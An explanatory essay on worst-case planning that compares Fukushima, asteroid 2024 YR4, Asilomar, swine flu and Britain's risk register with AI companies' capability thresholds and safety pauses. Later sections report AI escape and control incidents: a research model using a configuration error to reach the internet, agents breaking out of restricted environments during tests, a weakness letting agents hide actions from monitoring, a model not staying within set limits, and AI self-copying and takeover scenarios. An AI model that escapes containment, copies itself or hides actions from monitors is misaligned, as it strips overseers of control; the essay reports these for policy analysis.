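Sunstein, Schneier and Taleb disagree about how often to plan for the worst, but their arguments suggest some common conditions for doing so. One is that people who want a restriction should be able to describe how the harm would happen, in enough detail for others to look for missing steps. This would exclude the mugger's magic powers and Soares's unnamed weapons, but not an AI that copies itself beyond its developers' reach, since researchers can test each part of that scenario.

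The harm should also be irreversible, because otherwise people can usually learn from a small failure and correct it. The measure's cost should be acceptable even if the risk is near the bottom of the plausible range, and the measure should not create a comparable danger of its own, as an airstrike might. It also needs a review date. The European Commission's guidelines on precaution, adopted in 2000, include this condition, along with a comparison of costs and benefits and a requirement that measures be proportionate to the protection sought. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes precaution as paying a premium to keep choices open while new information arrives. Review is necessary because paying that premium makes no sense if nobody looks at the information.

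Stronger protection against the theft of model weights would meet all of these conditions. Thieves could use ordinary hacking, nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the companies have their own reasons to pay for the protection. A legal waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one could also qualify, if the law specified what the company must test in the meantime and expired unless legislators renewed it. An unlimited ban on superintelligence would give up too much in the view of anyone who thinks the risk is tiny, and nearly everyone else would object to the lack of a scheduled review.

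Richards and his colleagues list "checkpoints" on the way to extinction at which people could still intervene, such as the full automation of mining, chip-making and power supply, or AI control over weapons of mass destruction. If a review found that none of these was any closer, that would be a reason to relax a restriction. But they assume that AI must be able to manage without people, so their list would miss a takeover in which people kept the machines running.

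If the review found nothing new, the two sides would probably still disagree about what to do. Schneier would expect the restriction's supporters to justify it again, and without new evidence they might fail. Taleb and his colleagues would keep the restriction, because they think we can infer very little from a lack of evidence when a disaster can happen only once.

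## Worst-case planning in practice

Officials and engineers usually have to build a wall or order a vaccine before such disagreements are settled. Many plan for a *reasonable worst case*, the most severe version of an event that they judge plausible enough to prepare for, and accept that something worse could happen.

To judge their choice fairly, we have to ignore how things turned out. Buying a smoke alarm is not a mistake just because there is never a fire. If protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above *C*/*L*. A planner therefore doesn't need an exact probability, only a good reason to think it is above or below that ratio.

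### The wall at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station for tsunamis of about 3 metres, and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year, a government panel estimated a roughly 20% chance of a major tsunami-causing earthquake somewhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast within 30 years. A few years later, TEPCO engineers estimated a 10% chance that a wave would exceed the planned height within 50 years, and a roughly 1% chance that one would exceed 10 metres, the height of the ground under the main reactor buildings. In 2008, a simulation based on the panel's warning produced a wave of 15.7 metres.

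A wall against such a wave would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's assumptions and asked a society of civil engineers to review them. The review was still unfinished on 11 March 2011, when a wave of about 14 metres flooded the station and knocked out most of its backup power. Three reactors melted down, and some 150,000 people left their homes. The government later estimated the cost of the accident at ¥21.5 trillion.

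If the wall had cost ¥50 billion, *C*/*L* would have been about 0.2%, well below the engineers' 1%. Nobody knew *L* in 2008, but even half the loss would have given a ratio of only about 0.5%. TEPCO reasonably asked for a second opinion, because the 15.7-metre estimate came from a disputed model. But doing almost nothing in the meantime was much harder to justify, since the company could have fitted watertight doors to the generator and switchboard rooms.

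The doors might also have worked better than the wall. Japan's Supreme Court concluded in 2022 that a wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the real wave out, because the earthquake was much larger than the simulated one. Judges have disagreed about how much the managers should have foreseen. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it found the warning too weak to require urgent action.

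### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that would pass close to Earth in December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. A month later, the estimated chance of an impact passed 1%, the level at which astronomers had agreed in advance to issue a warning. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% six days later.

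Good measurements should produce both the rise and the fall, even though these can look like growing danger and then the correction of an error. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and is equally likely to cross at any point. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of an impact is 1%. Better observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the Earth is no longer on the line, the chance drops to almost nothing. About 97% of asteroids that reach 3.1% should turn out to be harmless.

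The precaution took some time on large telescopes and a few meetings of space agencies. Nobody ordered a mission to push the asteroid aside, which could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because almost eight years remained and more observations would soon show whether it would hit. Waiting was the right decision when the chance of impact was 3.1%, and a later rise to 50% would not have made that decision wrong.

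### Gene splicing and swine flu

In 1974, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments without agreeing on the probability of harm. They feared, among other things, that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might pick up a tumour virus's genes in a laboratory and carry them into the population. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with limits that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous. For many experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists postponed a few kinds of experiment and expected to revise the limits as they learned more.

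Most of what they learned was reassuring. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it did not settle in their guts. Researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice rarely became infected. The National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules in 1976, began relaxing them in 1978, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

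The limits made research slower and more expensive. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England, where it cloned the rat gene by mistake. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a pause, came to think the restrictions were unnecessary. But nobody could have known that in 1975, and a few years of extra care were reasonable because researchers used them to find out whether the danger was real.

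The American government's response to swine flu in 1976 also began sensibly. Early that year, a virus similar to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg report that experts privately put the chance of an epidemic at between 2% and 20%, but did not discuss these numbers with one another. The warning that reached the White House omitted this uncertainty. The health secretary wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

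Even if an epidemic would have killed only 100,000 people, a 2% chance meant 2,000 expected deaths. A perfectly effective vaccine would then have cost $67,500 for each death prevented, so making it was a good decision. Whether to inject it was a separate decision, but Ford made both at once. By October, when the injections began, the southern winter had passed and nobody had found an outbreak outside Fort Dix. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, had argued for storing the doses until another outbreak appeared. Waiting carried some risk, because flu can spread faster than clinics can vaccinate, but it became a better choice with each month that passed without an outbreak.

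About 45 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December. No pandemic came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. The government's mistake was having no plan to reconsider before the injections began, rather than preparing for a pandemic at all.

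### Britain's list of worst cases

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. According to the Cabinet Office, an earlier edition covered 89 risks and described a reasonable worst case for each. Officials leave out variations they consider extremely unlikely, then place each scenario in one of five bands for likelihood and one of five for impact. In the 2023 edition, they gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years.

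Covid exposed a weakness in this method. The 2017 edition included a flu pandemic that could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, and a separate outbreak of a new disease that could kill up to 100. The government had already spent about £560 million on a stockpile of antiviral flu drugs, which were no use against the coronavirus that went on to kill more than 200,000 people in Britain. Flu deserved a large share of the preparation because it had caused several pandemics in the previous century, but the figure of 100 was hard to defend even in 2017. It fit SARS, a coronavirus that had killed about 800 people worldwide in 2003, but planners had no good reason to assume the next new virus would spread as poorly. In 2024 the public inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

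The July 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI and quotes a minister saying that AI gives criminals new ways to carry them out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* notes that some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

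The additions that the Cabinet Office names do not include a loss of control over AI. In February, a member of Parliament had asked whether the next edition of the register would include one. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a "chronic risk". In the register, that means a long-term pressure on the country, as opposed to a sudden emergency with its own worst-case scenario.

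The register's scales would suit human extinction badly in any case. Over five years, Hubinger's estimate of 10% in ten years becomes just over 5%, in the second-highest band for likelihood, while the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 becomes about 0.02%, in the lowest. In the 2023 edition, the highest band for deaths began at 1,000, so officials would have given the same score to a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everyone.

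In July 2026, the government also set out five AI scenarios for 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off, for departments to test their policies against, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Using several scenarios makes planners less likely to repeat their mistake before Covid. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised better preparation for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and told developers not to release systems they cannot control. But ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, as saying that the announcement places no obligation on developers.

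### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers therefore still make many of these decisions themselves. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a company has to add safeguards before going further with a model. Companies set thresholds for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the safeguards if tests showed that a model had crossed the threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Under this "cannot rule out" rule, an unclear test result leads to more protection, so a company gains nothing by testing badly. But no test can rule out a danger completely, and the rule lets the company decide whether a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold is low enough, or a 0.1% chance.

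Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards and adopted them as a precaution.

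Some of the safeguards were programs that checked conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of help with weapons. Others protected the model's weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure computers, which would slow a thief down because a frontier model's weights are so large. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours, during which staff might notice the theft. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs and accepted that the filters would sometimes block harmless questions. It said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

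Given what Anthropic knew, this was a sound decision. The safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack, and the company could practise using them before it was sure it needed them. But they did not fully cover the worst case, since Anthropic designed them mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticises the company for also dropping an earlier promise to define the next level of safeguards before it reached this one. One reader asked whether a company that only treats a model *as if* it had crossed the threshold has technically broken such a promise. A provisional rating can therefore make it harder to tell whether a company has met its other obligations.

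In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but gave it the rating and switched on the safeguards. The results of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear benefit don't make that decision wrong, because they came seven months later.

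### Astra and the pauses at OpenAI

The rule was much more burdensome when OpenAI applied it to GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

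OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single alarm.

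OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the company was partly responding to harm that had already happened rather than acting on foresight alone. The same document, dated 1 September, gives Astra the Critical rating. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The document came 25 days after OpenAI said it could not rule this out. If the company had waited for proof, it would have kept using the model under weaker controls for most of August.

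OpenAI released Astra despite the rating because it requires only sufficient safeguards at that threshold, and it decided that Astra had them. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have had to get past other filters. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. These are real protections, but OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and it also set the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the results.

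OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which revealed previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

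The clearest commercial sacrifice involved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so the pause delayed the product line but did not end it. OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

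### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed a promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

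A reasonable argument supports both exceptions. If a careful company stops and a careless one builds the same system three months later, the public has gained only three months and may have lost the careful company's influence. But Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is too short to count as a significant lead, Anthropic would almost never have to pause. The new policy is therefore weakest under competition, when the old promise would have mattered most, because competition is the main reason a company would be tempted to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

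Anthropic can still choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which he adds that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general releases, but the quoted paragraph is only about pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

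Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company did no work for six weeks and kept that pace for the rest of the year, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as it did the year before.

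Moving staff may cost Anthropic more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares, which had traded for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading can't show that caution is profitable, but it weakens the claim that shareholders will always punish caution.

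### Who decides, who checks and what would relax a precaution

The historical planners and the AI companies differ most in how far outsiders could test or overrule their decisions.

| Case | Who decided | Who could check | What would relax the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | TEPCO | A regulator that received the 15.7-metre estimate four days before the disaster | TEPCO postponed the wall without new evidence |
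| 2024 YR4 | Space agencies, using thresholds agreed in advance | Anyone able to calculate an orbit from the published observations | A lower chance of impact |
| Gene splicing | Scientists, then a government agency | Expert committees | Experiments on whether the bacteria survive and spread |
| Swine flu | The president and Congress | Scientific advisers | Nobody had decided in advance |
| UK register | The Cabinet Office | Outside experts and Parliament | A new assessment |
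| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Outside testers whom OpenAI admits | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Outside evaluators whom Anthropic admits | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

Like TEPCO, the AI companies own the dangerous equipment, pay for the protection and know more than anyone outside. They have responded to weaker evidence than TEPCO did, and have published more about it. But an outsider who disagrees with them has little power. For example, in February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, according to its own comparison, and then removed it from its list of safety goals.

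Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the evaluators do not have the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can act on a bad result. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, and Mowshowitz asks how the company would know.

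The two companies now propose different remedies. Amodei wants a law that lets government agencies, or testers they license, block the training or release of a model. OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared thresholds, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say who would verify the results or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. It adds that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Amodei's plan is closer to the rules that followed Asilomar, because it lets someone who does not profit from a project stop it.

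Precautions for AI are also harder to relax, even with good evidence, because the models change so quickly. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* hardly changed between 1975 and 1980, so an experiment on it remained relevant for years, and an asteroid's orbit follows known physical laws. By the time the novice trial was published, companies had released stronger models than those it tested, so even a clearly reassuring result would have justified relaxing safeguards only on models that were going out of use. To relax them on the latest models, a company needs either much faster tests or evidence that applies to a whole series of models, such as proof that a safeguard works however capable the model is.

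Anthropic will face this problem in January 2027. It has to decide by then whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training, and it has said it will extend the delay if they have not. It also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If Anthropic specifies in the policy what evidence would justify going ahead, outsiders can at least judge whether it has followed its own rule.
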